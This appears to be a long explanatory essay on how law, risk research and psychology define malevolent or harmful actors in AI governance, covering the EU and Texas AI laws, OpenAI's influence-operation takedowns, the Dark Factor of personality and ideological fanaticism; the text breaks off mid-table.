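The EU amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the changes include new bans on using AI to make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. White & Case lists no change to the ban on manipulation. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

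### The Texas Act: intent required

Texas moved from a bill about risk to a law about intent. According to *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026), the first bill, from December 2024, resembled the EU's AI Act and a similar law in Colorado. It included impact assessments and compulsory tests for bias. Industry objected, and the Trump administration favoured lighter regulation. The bill's sponsor filed a much shorter version in March 2025, and the governor signed it that June.

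The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a manner that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage a person" to harm themselves, harm someone else or commit a crime. Its ban on systems that violate constitutional rights applies only to people whose "sole intent" is to violate those rights, so a developer who also wants to make money may escape it. The Act separately bans intentional discrimination, but evidence that a system has worse results for one group isn't enough by itself to prove intent.

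Only the state's attorney general can sue under these bans, and he must first give the offender 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, with further daily penalties if the violation continues. The Act also protects defendants who discover a violation through their own testing. This is a sensible addition to an intent rule, which could otherwise encourage companies to avoid finding out what their products do, because a company that has seen the evidence finds it harder to deny intent.

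The Act's text hasn't changed since the governor signed it, and Driscoll expects no legislative session until 2027. By June 2026 nobody had faced a lawsuit or penalty under it. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, had predicted that the state would review many companies and punish few.

Driscoll points out that Texas also has an older consumer-protection law, which requires less proof than the intent standard. In October 2026 the attorney general, Ken Paxton, used it to sue OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In his announcement (The Post Newspaper, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, 2026), he blames a long list of harms on the company's wish to win the AI race and make fortunes "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". He does not suggest that OpenAI wanted to hurt Texans. OpenAI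 replied that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce its risks, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

Paxton may have chosen the older law for other reasons, such as avoiding the 60-day wait. Still, Texas needs a rule that doesn't depend on a wish to harm to bring cases like this one. The European Commission also uses consumer law to interpret its own ban. Under consumer law, a misleading practice can be unlawful whatever the trader intended.

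### One chatbot under both laws

The Commission's guidelines describe a chatbot that a company designs to help people live healthily. The chatbot exploits some users' weaknesses and urges them to exercise without rest or water, and one has a heart attack. The table compares how the two bans on manipulation would apply to this example under different states of mind. It assumes that the chatbot's technique and the harm meet the European conditions. It also assumes that a Texas court would treat such exercise as physical self-harm, which is doubtful.

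| The company's state of mind | EU AI Act | Texas Act |
|---|---|---|
| It built the chatbot to injure people | Banned | Banned |
| It knows that users are collapsing but changes nothing, because they keep paying | Banned | Probably not banned, unless a court infers that it wants them to collapse |
| It suspected a danger and skipped the tests | Banned | Not banned |
| It never considered the danger, though it should have | Banned | Not banned |
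| It took proper precautions, and the cause was something it couldn't have foreseen | Probably not banned | Not banned |

The second row is the least certain, because intent usually has to be inferred from circumstances. Mondaq's *Texas Joins The AI Regulation Wave* gives the example of an employer that keeps using an AI tool after its own audits repeatedly find that the tool marks down staff from a protected group. Regulators may treat the continued use as evidence against the employer, even if the tool was neutral at first. If courts accept such arguments, a law that requires a harmful purpose will in practice also cover some people who knew about the harm but did not aim to cause it.

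The Texas Act is stricter than the European one in another kind of case. Suppose a man releases a chatbot that tells lonely people to kill themselves, but it is so crude that nobody takes it seriously. He has broken the Texas rule, which doesn't require a victim or even a likely one, but probably not the European rule, which requires significant harm to be reasonably likely. His intention is still a better predictor of what he would do with a more capable chatbot than the fact that this one failed.

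### "Malicious use" as a category of risk

Risk researchers use "malicious" more loosely than lawyers do. The phrase "malicious use" comes mainly from a 2018 report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen colleagues. The report's definition covers all practices intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It excludes dangers that arise from the interaction of actors who mean no harm, such as a race in which competing developers neglect safety.

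The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud and other crime, influence campaigns, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Many people who misuse AI in these ways, such as fraudsters who only want money, have no ill will toward their victims.

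These categories mostly describe how a harm reaches its victims, so they can hide differences between the people responsible. If a product injures customers because it doesn't work properly, the injuries are classed under malfunctions, whether the company had no warning or its chief executive read every warning and ignored them. More testing could help the first company, but the second already has the test results, so the remedy is to replace the chief executive or fine the company heavily.

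The AI Risk Repository, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is a database of AI risks taken from published classifications. Its team labels a risk intentional if the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, unintentional if the harm is an unexpected outcome, and "other" if the source doesn't make this clear. In the first release, in August 2024, the team labeled 35% of 777 risks intentional, 37% unintentional and the rest other. The database has grown since then, so these shares may have changed.

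The percentages count entries in other people's lists, so a rare risk that many authors mention can outweigh a common one that few do. They don't show that about a third of the danger from AI comes from people who wish harm. The "intentional" label also covers outcomes that someone expects but doesn't want. If an executive expects her product to injure people and doesn't care, the harm would count as intentional here, but under the *Model Penal Code* she has at most acted knowingly. The label can also apply to a goal that an AI system pursues, with no ill-intentioned person involved.

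### How companies infer intent from use

AI companies have to judge users' intentions from their behaviour. A single request rarely reveals much, since a request to polish an article about a war could come from an honest journalist. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes looking for patterns of behaviour rather than judging each exchange in isolation.

In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators revealed themselves mainly through their requests. According to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, in which they described running a fake think tank in Latin America. They also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding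 activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news report about one of these events led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

In the Iranian case, much of the evidence came from the operators' accounts and coordination. They invented seven journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names in about a dozen outlets. One was supposedly an American freelance writer, but Instagram's information placed his account in Iran, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports. In an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), users ran fake American and Chinese-immigrant personas and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several social media platforms. A person might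 have an innocent reason to use a pen name or automate a login, but it is hard to think of one for doing all this at once.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them or what they want. OpenAI was therefore looking for deception, and the evidence for that is good. The evidence that the operators wished anyone harm is much weaker. OpenAI thought the Iranian activity looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, and people paid to write propaganda may not care about its effects.

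The Russian campaign also shows how easily such inferences can go wrong. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the think tank's local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. Anyone who judged them by what their work achieved would have taken them for propagandists. The operators' own statements weren't reliable either. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, including ones they had no part in, and OpenAI couldn't corroborate all their claims. Outsiders can check even less, because OpenAI didn't disclose how many accounts it had banned or identify the ultimate operators.

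The cases that companies publish are also probably unrepresentative. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that the Russians had used AI to save work and that this helped get them caught. More careful operators could write their own reports and divide the rest of the work between several AI systems, so that no single company sees the pattern. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese operator who used more than one model.

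OpenAI can reasonably close an account on evidence too weak for a criminal conviction, since wrongly losing an account harms someone much less than wrongly going to prison. But a ban is poor evidence of a person's character, and a researcher who counted banned users as malevolent actors would include people who were only doing a job.

### Which of the six actors an intent rule reaches

A rule that requires purpose covers both the sadist and the zealot. The zealot can't defend himself by pointing to his good cause, or by saying that he would have spared his enemies if they had surrendered, because a conditional purpose still counts. In practice, the sadist may escape the law because he leads a country and may control its courts.

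The same rule doesn't cover the indifferent executive. If her engineers tell her that the product will certainly injure people, she acts knowingly when she sells it, and if they tell her that it might, she acts recklessly. Ordinary criminal law can punish her in either case, but a law like the Texas Act would apply only if a court inferred purpose from her refusal to act. The European ban doesn't require purpose, but it would apply only if her product harmed people by manipulating them.

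A developer who skips tests in a race to release a system, out of pride, is reckless if she understands what the tests were for. If her pride has convinced her that the system is safe, she may only be negligent. Self-deception can therefore make her less culpable in law, even though it doesn't reduce the risk to other people.

The well-meaning leaker intends to publish the model but doesn't intend what other people do with it. He may have been reckless about that, though proving it would require evidence of what he foresaw. Prosecuting him for taking the weights might be easier, because he did that on purpose. Cunningham likewise pleaded guilty to stealing the gas meter and got six months, although the gas was far more dangerous than the theft. A penalty for taking company property might be similarly light compared with the danger of releasing a powerful AI model.

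An intent rule is least useful against the harmful organisation, where each employee knows only a small part of the work. The *Model Penal Code* allows a corporation to count as an actor where relevant, but a prosecutor may not find anyone whose purpose or knowledge could be treated as the organisation's own. Under an effect rule like the European one, a regulator can instead examine what the system did to people and what precautions the organisation took.

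## Malevolence as a set of personality traits

The trait-based definition of malevolence depends on how a person tends to behave over the years, whereas a court would consider what they meant to do on a particular day. A person can meet the definition without ever having had the chance to do much harm. This makes it attractive to anyone choosing a leader for an AI laboratory, because they could use a personality test before any damage is done rather than rely on a lawsuit afterward. But the definition is only useful if psychologists can measure these traits, and if powerful people who have them do more harm than others.

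### The dark tetrad and its common core

Sadism, the enjoyment of other people's suffering, is the simplest of the four traits in the dark tetrad. The other three each combine several features, as *What is malevolence?* describes them:

- Psychopathy combines two groups of features. One consists of callousness, lack of guilt, low fear and a readiness to lie and manipulate. The other consists of impulsive, reckless and antisocial behaviour, without long-term goals.
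- Machiavellianism combines a view of people as easy to exploit, and deserving it, with a strategic use of them for one's own ambitions.
- Narcissism is self-importance with a sense of entitlement and a willingness to exploit others. Psychologists often separate grandiose narcissists from vulnerable ones, who have low self-esteem and envy easily.

Not everything on this list is malevolent. Low fear is useful to a firefighter, and a lack of long-term goals may harm only the person who has it. People who score high on one of the four traits also tend to score high on the others. In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler proposed that a single tendency underlies all four traits and other unpleasant ones, such as spitefulness. They named it the Dark Factor of Personality, or D.

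"The Dark Core of Personality" defines D, the dark factor of personality, as a general tendency to maximise one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", along with beliefs that justify doing so. "Utility" here means anything a person wants, including money, status, pleasure or a feeling of superiority, and "disutility" means any harm or loss to someone else. D requires some justifying belief, but it can be different for each person. One may think that the world is a jungle, another that his victims are stupid and deserve what they get.

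The three verbs in the definition describe different kinds of people. According to *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019), someone high in D might hardly notice the harm they do, which is typical of psychopathy. They might also notice and not care, which is typical of Machiavellianism, or enjoy it, as sadists do. A definition based on intent separates the person who enjoys the harm from the other two. D puts all three on one scale, so a manager who ignores injuries can score as high as one who enjoys them.

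### How a common factor comes out of separate scales

Researchers can't observe D directly, so they infer it from correlations among people's answers, using a method called factor analysis. A small invented example shows the steps.

Suppose a thousand people fill in questionnaires on callousness, manipulation and spite, and a researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of scores. A correlation of 1 means the two scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no such connection. In this example, callousness correlates with manipulation at 0.56 and with spite at 0.48, and manipulation correlates with spite at 0.42.

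1. The researcher assumes that one hidden tendency affects all three scores and that nothing else connects them. Each score, put on a standard scale, is then *x* = λ*D* + *e*. The number λ, or "loading", is how strongly *D* affects that score, and *e* is everything peculiar to the one questionnaire.
2. If the assumption is right, the correlation between any two scores equals the product of their loadings. For callousness and manipulation, λ₁ × λ₂ = 0.56.
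3. The three equations have one solution with positive loadings. The square of the callousness loading is 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, so the loading is 0.8, and the other two are 0.7 and 0.6. Squaring a loading gives the share of people's differences on that questionnaire that the factor accounts for, which is 64% for callousness and 36% for spite.
4. Three correlations yield three loadings exactly, so they can't test the assumption. A fourth questionnaire can. If greed has a loading of 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If greed and spite turn out to correlate at 0.50, something besides the common factor connects them.

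Moshagen and his colleagues handle such extra connections with a "bifactor" model, in which each answer depends on D, on a second factor specific to one trait, and on chance. A question about spite might have a loading of 0.6 on D and 0.3 on the spite factor. D would then account for 0.6² ÷ (0.6² + 0.3²), or 80%, of the variation the question shares with other questions.

The 2018 study applied this model to 93 questions from nine questionnaires. One of the nine traits was moral disengagement, which the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* explains as a style of thinking that allows people to behave unethically without distress. The study found a single general factor, though about a quarter of the questions were only weakly related to it. A follow-up found that people kept much the same rank on D over four years. Their D scores also predicted their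 separate dark traits four years later, often about as well as earlier scores on those same traits did. This stability matters for the definition because an unstable trait would not help predict how someone will use power.

The 2018 set of questions had a flaw. Only 10 of the 93 described decent behaviour, so anyone inclined to agree with whatever they read would have looked wicked. For the 2019 paper, the team started again with 184 questions on 12 dark traits and reworded about a third of them, so that half pointed each way. Press coverage of D had brought a large number of people to the team's website, where they answered random selections of the questions. Among 74,477 of them, the strongest factor accounted for 27% of all the variation in answers to 162 questions, and none of the 13 others accounted for more than about 3%. After discarding weak and repetitive questions, the team tested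 118 on another 77,218 people. D accounted for an average of 78% of what these questions had in common. (This percentage is higher partly because it leaves out the chance variation in each answer.)

The team then used a search algorithm to select the 70 questions that best captured D, and from those made shorter versions with 35 and 16 questions. In a new group of 6,838 people, D accounted for 85% of what the 70 questions had in common.

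These figures are impressive, but the team had kept the questions that followed D and dropped those that didn't. The paper acknowledges that this helps to explain why so little remained of the separate traits. For instance, after the team dropped several questions on recklessness, the remaining questions about psychopathy had nothing in common beyond D. A common factor also doesn't prove a common cause. Distrust might make people callous, and callous behaviour might give them reasons to distrust others, so the two could go together in most people without a single tendency behind them. This may not matter much for predicting behaviour, but it would matter to someone who hoped to cure malevolence by treating its source.

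### Sixteen questions and three tests of behaviour

The 16-question version, D16, takes a few minutes. People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements include "It's wise to keep track of information that you can use against people later," "It is hard for me to see someone suffering" and "Most people deserve respect."

Eight of the 16 statements describe a decent attitude, and the scorer reverses those answers by subtracting them from 6. Suppose a man strongly agrees that it is wise to collect damaging information (5), disagrees that suffering is hard to watch (2, reversed to 4) and agrees that most people deserve respect (4, reversed to 2). His average on these three is 3.7. His D16 score is the average of all 16. According to *What is malevolence?*, a score of 4 would put him at about the 97th percentile of those who have taken the test on the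 website. Visitors to a website about dark personalities aren't a random sample, so his rank among people in general could be different.

D16 scores seem stable in the short term. When 77 people retook the questionnaire after about five weeks, their first and second scores correlated at 0.90.

Moshagen and colleagues also compared people's answers with their behavior. In one test, participants tossed a coin twice in private and could skip a tedious job of counting letters in made-up words if they reported two heads. In another, they divided points worth real money between themselves and a stranger. A third test, of sadism, let them give up some of their own money to leave the stranger with even less. D16 scores correlated with cheating at 0.36, with selfish division at 0.46 and with paying to hurt the stranger at 0.23.

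People with high scores therefore behave worse on average, even when they lose something by it. But the scores account for only about 5% of the differences in behaviour in the sadism test (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The stakes were also tiny, with a bonus of at most £4. These results are weak evidence of what a given person would do with an army or an AGI.

### How common dark traits are

Because dark traits vary by degree, the number of "psychopaths" or "narcissists" depends on where a researcher draws the line. *What is malevolence?* takes its estimates for psychopathy from a 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues, which combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults in Western countries. Its estimates for narcissistic personality disorder, a clinical diagnosis, come from Trull and colleagues (2010), who used a survey of 43,093 American adults, and from a 2020 meta-analysis by Winsper and colleagues.

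| What the researchers counted | Estimated share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, by all instruments together | 4.5% | 1.6% to 7.9% |
| Psychopathy, by the Hare checklist alone | 1.2% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder: five of nine symptoms, at least one of which causes problems socially or at work | 6.2% | not reported |
| The same disorder in the same American survey, if every symptom counted must cause distress or impairment | 1.0% | not reported |
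| The same disorder, in the 2020 meta-analysis | 1.9% | 0.1% to 5.6% |

The two American figures describe the same people. The first is six times the second only because it includes those whose narcissism mostly doesn't bother them or hold them back. Doctors have good reason to leave such people out, since they don't need treatment, but a board choosing a chief executive should worry about them more, because a thriving narcissist is more likely to get the job.

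Answers to single questions can look far more alarming. The statement about making some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell, comes from D16. The 17% who endorsed it in the international survey were the 6.4% who strongly agreed and the 10.3% who agreed. These percentages are not weighted to match each country's population. Some respondents, perhaps 4%, were probably joking or careless, but according to *What is malevolence?*, people are more likely to hide such wishes than to invent them.

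The answers show that the wish isn't rare. But agreeing has no consequences, so nobody can tell from the answers what respondents would do if they had an enemy in their power. One question is also a much poorer measure than a whole scale. Only about 3% of the website's visitors average 4 or more on D. A definition of malevolence based on the single question would cover one person in six, making it useless for identifying the people to fear.

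### Seeking power, gaining it and doing harm with it

Traits that are rare in the population could still be common among leaders. People who have them might be more likely to seek power, more likely to get it when they try, or both, in which case the effects multiply. If 4% of a population is highly callous, and callous people are twice as likely as others to compete for leadership and 1.5 times as likely to win when they do, they would make up about 11% of leaders. Whether they would do more harm than other leaders is a separate question. The evidence on seeking power, gaining it and doing harm with it differs in quality.

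The best evidence links these traits to seeking power. *What is malevolence?* cites a 2019 study by Houston in which all four traits of the dark tetrad were associated with a stronger desire for power, especially narcissism and psychopathy. O'Reilly and Pfeffer (2021) found that narcissists were more willing than others to engage in office politics and thought they were better at it. The evidence is weaker for sadism, because sadists may want dominance only to the extent that they are also narcissistic or psychopathic.

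Politicians offer a more direct test. Maier and colleagues (2022) asked candidates for German state parliaments six questions that measure D. The candidates scored about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students, a large gap on a scale from 1 to 5. It is striking that people in public life admitted to so much. But students are an imperfect comparison, since they differ from politicians in age and experience. The sample also includes candidates who lost, so the study is evidence about who runs for office, not who wins. Comparing winning candidates with losing ones would be more informative about the second question.

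Much of the evidence on gaining power comes from business. The 2021 meta-analysis estimated the prevalence of psychopathy at 12.9% in samples from certain professional groups, including managers and executives, nearly three times the general figure. In a study by Babiak and colleagues (2010), people with psychopathic traits were poor managers and team players, and their subordinates gave them bad reviews. But they communicated well and seemed to think strategically, and their superiors sometimes rated them highly. Such an employee could easily rise in a company where only superiors decide on promotions.

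Other results suggest the opposite or show little connection. Psychopathy, especially its impulsive side, is also associated with imprisonment, homelessness and psychiatric admissions. Narcissists make a good first impression but tend to lose favour as people get to know them. A study that followed 1,526 people found only a weak link between narcissism and supervising others at work, and it relied on self-reports.

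How much these traits help people gain power probably depends on the setting. Nai and Maier (2023) cite evidence that narcissism helps leaders most in turbulent or highly competitive times, and Colgan (2013) argues that revolutionary politics selects for ambition, ruthlessness and a taste for risk. *What is malevolence?* sees this as a reason to worry about the years around the arrival of transformative AI, which may be chaotic. Most of the data come from Western democracies. In a dictatorship, the competition for the top may be so brutal that the rarity of ruthless people in the population hardly matters.

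The evidence that dark traits make leaders more harmful is the weakest, although the definition depends on it most. Althaus and Baumann cite Gallagher and Allen (2014), who found that American presidents with higher altruism scores were less likely to use military force. They also compare the great tyrants with rulers such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who came to power in fairly autocratic systems too but whose policies did some good. If only the system mattered, these rulers should have behaved like Stalin. The comparison is reasonable, but Althaus and Baumann chose the examples themselves, and they call the evidence linking malevolent leaders to broad dangers such as great-power war fairly weak.

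Dark traits don't always hurt a leader's reputation. Watts and colleagues (2013) found that experts rate American presidents as more narcissistic than the general population, and that presidents with more grandiose narcissism tend to have a higher reputation for greatness. Historians may admire presidents for winning wars that a more modest person would have avoided, so a reputation for greatness doesn't show that a president did little harm. Still, the finding suggests that a high narcissism score alone is a poor reason to expect a disaster.

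### Callous people with self-control

Psychopathy scales give weight to impulsiveness, most visibly in the best-known of them, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (the Hare checklist). An assessor completes it from an interview and a review of records. Most of its 20 items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers cruelty, grandiosity, manipulativeness and lack of guilt, and Factor 2 covers impulsiveness, angry reactions and a lack of realistic goals.

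The assessor gives each item 0, 1 or 2 points, and the usual cut-off in North America is 30 points out of 40. A person needs points on at least 15 items to reach it, more than Factor 1 contains. A cruel, guiltless and manipulative man who plans carefully and never loses his temper could therefore get the maximum score on Factor 1 and still not count as a psychopath.

Althaus and Baumann think he is probably more dangerous than someone who scores high on both factors. They add that he is unlikely ever to take the test. People usually get a diagnosis because they are in distress or in trouble with the law, and he is neither. Much of the research on psychopathy comes from prisons, so it describes people who got caught. The 1.2% figure in the table leaves out most of the people whom AI governance should worry about.

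D does better in this respect. Moshagen and colleagues removed questions such as whether people avoid dangerous situations, because they found that the answers had little to do with the rest of the dark traits. They also cite an experiment by Jones and Paulhus (2017), in which people high in any of the "dark triad" traits (the tetrad without sadism) cheated more when they were unlikely to get caught. When punishment was likely, only psychopathy still predicted cheating. This fits Schopenhauer's view that fear of reprisal holds back a great deal of malice, and it is encouraging for anyone designing safeguards.

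Antagonistic people, who have a drive to hurt others, are easier to notice than merely callous ones, because they make threats, hold grudges and gloat. A callous person who isn't antagonistic may be pleasant company for years, since he has no reason to hurt anyone until it becomes useful. Colleagues who look out for rage and cruelty could therefore fail to suspect him. When hurting someone does become useful, compassion won't hold him back, and only the prospect of losing something himself, not an appeal to compassion, might change his mind.

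### Is D just an old trait with a frightening name?

Psychologists had ways of describing unkind people long before D. Agreeableness, one of the "Big Five" traits in the most common model of personality, covers warmth, trust and willingness to cooperate. A rival model, HEXACO, adds Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and freedom from greed. Volmer, Koch and Wolff (2019) report a criticism from Hodson and colleagues that the dark triad traits share little more than low Honesty-Humility, which would make D the low end of a trait psychologists already measured.

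D's defenders have replied to these objections. In *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality*, Horsten, Moshagen and colleagues (2021) argue that D differs from low Honesty-Humility in both concept and data. A paper in Horsten's dissertation (2023) describes D and Agreeableness as "functionally different constructs", and one in Scholz's dissertation looks beyond low Agreeableness to explain antagonistic disorders. One theoretical difference is that D includes beliefs that justify harm, and harm that people do even when they lose by it. D and low Honesty-Humility may also differ on greed. In the 2019 data, D accounted for only a little over half of what the questions about greed had in common, less than for any other trait, so a person can apparently be greedy, and thus low in Honesty-Humility, without being especially dark.

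Members of the team that proposed D wrote or co-wrote all these replies, and outsiders may find them less convincing. D is also useful for connecting two fields that had separate vocabularies. Hilbig et al. (2020) found that dark traits, when described in terms of D, correspond strongly to the socially harmful disorders that clinicians study.

The outcome of this debate matters less for governance than one might expect. If the critics are right, a trait-based definition can replace "high D" with "extremely low Honesty-Humility" and still pick out many of the same people. The new wording would also be an improvement, because it would make them seem less like a separate kind of person.

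### Faking, hindsight and sincere beliefs

A more practical difficulty is that people can fake their answers, and the reversed statements in D16 don't prevent this. They correct for people who agree with everything, which is useful. *An Examination of the Role of Inverted Dark Tetrad Items* argues that a popular short test of the dark tetrad is more open to flattering answers and other biases because it has no reversed statements. But an applicant who wants to look kind can still see that he should say suffering is hard to watch.

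People answering a personality questionnaire have little reason to lie in anonymous research, and the link between their answers and their cheating suggests that many are fairly honest. They have a strong reason to lie in a job interview. *What is malevolence?* points out that people who fake their answers on such a test are plausibly more worrying than those who don't, so the test would tend to miss the people it is most important to find. Self-reports are therefore reasonable evidence about groups but very poor evidence about a particular candidate. Reports from former colleagues might be better evidence, though whether candidates should be tested at all is a separate question.

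Past leaders such as Stalin can't fill in personality questionnaires, so judgments of their traits rest on biographies. Some psychiatrists have proposed that many dictators had "malignant narcissism", a combination of narcissistic disorder, antisocial behaviour, sadism that the person is comfortable with and a deeply paranoid outlook. But biographers know what a leader went on to do, which can bias their accounts. Althaus and Baumann concede that historians may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

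This objection is serious because the problem it describes could produce an apparent link between dark traits and atrocities even if none existed. It applies less to specific, well-documented acts. Althaus and Baumann cite accounts that Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims and ordered that their loved ones watch. Identifying such orders takes less interpretation than judging someone's "grandiosity." But leaders mostly commit such acts after taking power, so the acts can't show that anyone could have predicted them. Researchers could better test whether they were predictable by asking people to rate leaders from records of their early lives, with the names and later careers removed.

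*What is malevolence?* argues that people who sincerely care about a good cause can still be malevolent, though many assume otherwise. Hitler, for example, was a vegetarian on moral grounds and described the slaughter of animals in gruesome detail at dinner to try to put his guests off their meat. Stalin repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before it could bring him any power. The paper also describes "communal narcissists", who need admiration as other narcissists do but seek it for being exceptionally caring. It suggests that the effective altruism movement may appeal to such people. Some of the paper's authors became interested in malevolence after dealing with highly narcissistic and Machiavellian members of the movement.

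These cases are consistent with a trait-based definition, which concerns what people are like, not what they believe. Under D, the beliefs that people use to justify harm can include a noble cause. But the cases show that a developer's sincere wish to benefit humanity doesn't prove that she will treat people decently when they get in her way.

### The six actors by their traits

The sadist is also malevolent under this definition, because he has enjoyed watching suffering often enough for it to be a trait rather than a passing mood.

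The indifferent executive's classification changes most. She isn't malevolent under an intent-based definition, but callousness is close to the centre of D, and "noticing without caring" describes her well. Under a trait-based definition, she is malevolent if she is like this in general. If she is considerate to everyone outside work and has only stopped listening to her engineers, her D score might be ordinary. In either case, she probably wouldn't score high on the Hare checklist, since nothing about her suggests impulsiveness.

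The known facts about the zealot aren't enough to classify him. He takes no pleasure in violence. He might be gentle at home and ready to die for his cause, in which case he would not be pursuing his own gain. Or he might be a narcissist who has found a cause that suits him. The two men would be classified differently under the definition, although both would use as much violence as the cause requires.

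A proud racer who can't bear to come second, but who feels for other people and wouldn't exploit them, probably isn't malevolent on this definition, even if her pride ends in a catastrophe. She could get a low score even though pride sounds like narcissism. When Moshagen and colleagues chose questions about narcissism, they favoured rivalry and exploitation over simple self-regard, and the 16-question version of their questionnaire has no questions from the narcissism scales.

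The leak alone is no evidence that the well-meaning leaker has dark traits. He could be a communal narcissist who sees himself as the saviour of mankind, but a modest and conscientious person might have done the same.

The harmful organisation has no personality to measure. Its thousands of employees presumably have the usual range of trait scores, but a few managers may have been promoted partly because they were callous, and the definition would apply to them. If replacing those managers with kinder people who met the same targets left the damage unchanged, their traits didn't cause it.

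## People who do harm because they think it right

The intent-based and trait-based definitions may both fail to cover zealots, who may have neither ill will in the strict sense nor dark traits. Even so, few of the people a zealot considers enemies would want him in charge of a powerful AI system.

Althaus, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, use the term "ideological fanatics" for people who do harm because they think it right. They treat fanatics as a separate danger from malevolent people, whom they define by dark traits. They also try to measure how much harm fanatics have done and how many ordinary people share one of the fanatics' worst wishes.

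### What makes someone a fanatic

Althaus and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three features, which they call the "fanatical triad":

- Absolute certainty. The fanatic believes that a book, a leader or a party cannot be wrong, and he treats doubt as wicked. The Khmer Rouge, the communists who ruled Cambodia in the late 1970s, had a slogan that their organisation could not make mistakes.
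- A division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them". The evil camp can be very large, since it may include anyone who disagrees on a single point. The jihadist group ISIS murdered other Muslims for not being devout enough.
- Readiness to use any means, including mass murder.

Certainty, hatred and willingness to use violence all come in degrees, and the most dangerous people have a lot of all three. A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probably true could still change his mind. Someone who is certain of his beliefs but hates nobody has little reason to harm people on a large scale, and someone who hates others but rejects violence may only express that hatred in words.

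Strong moral conviction is not enough to make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King held views that were radical for his time, but he differed from a fanatic in his humility and in the limits on what he would do to win. He was open to evidence, sought allies of other races and opposed violence. Most cases are less clear. Althaus and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Skitka and others, which found that people with stronger moral convictions were less tolerant and less cooperative.

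In *Group Fanaticism and Narratives of Ressentiment*, the philosopher Paul Katsafanas explains why a fanatic can't tolerate people who disagree with him. On his account, a fanatic holds a sacred value, meaning one he refuses to weigh against anything else or expose to ordinary criticism. He needs this value to keep his sense of who he is. He feels it is threatened when other people don't accept it, and he identifies with a group that shares it. A stranger's disagreement therefore threatens his value, his group and himself, and this disposes him to violent intolerance. A Catholic who believes innocent human life is inviolable has a sacred value too, but she isn't a fanatic if she can live contentedly among people who reject it.

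Katsafanas doesn't think that promoting violence is enough to make a group fanatical, because the Allied governments of the Second World War would then count as fanatical for fighting the Nazis. Anyone who applies the triad could wrongly count the Allies as fanatical too, because many people in the Allied countries were sure that their enemy was evil, and their governments bombed cities. To exclude the Allies, one has to show that they didn't think every German was irredeemable, or that there were things they would not have done to win.

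The triad is easier to apply than Katsafanas's account, because outsiders can look for it in speeches and actions, whereas a fragile sense of self is hard to see. Fanatics often announce their views because they usually want converts, while callous people have good reason to hide their character. Hitler set out all three features in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin advocated a "war of extermination" in 1906. Such statements help outsiders predict danger, although many people who write violent pamphlets never gain power.

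Fanaticism also differs from totalitarianism, a political system in which the rulers control almost all of public and private life. Althaus and colleagues think fanaticism usually comes first. People who believe much of humanity is evil won't want to give those people votes and rights, so they build a totalitarian state if they can. A fanatic with a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might not even need a state, so fanatics could remain dangerous even if every totalitarian government were gone.

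### How many deaths fanatics have caused

Althaus and colleagues compiled a list of 116 mass killings since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each. About 266 million people died in them, 181 million (68%) in the ten worst. They judged fanaticism to be one of the handful of most important causes of eight of those ten. The eight include the Taiping Rebellion, a religious war in nineteenth-century China, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and three entries that together make up the Second World War. Of the other two, they attribute the killings in King Leopold's Congo mainly to greed and the First World War mainly to rivalry between great powers.

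They also classified the killers by motive and type of government for events that each killed more than 500,000 people, 253 million in all.

| Who did the killing | Deaths | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **By motive** | | |
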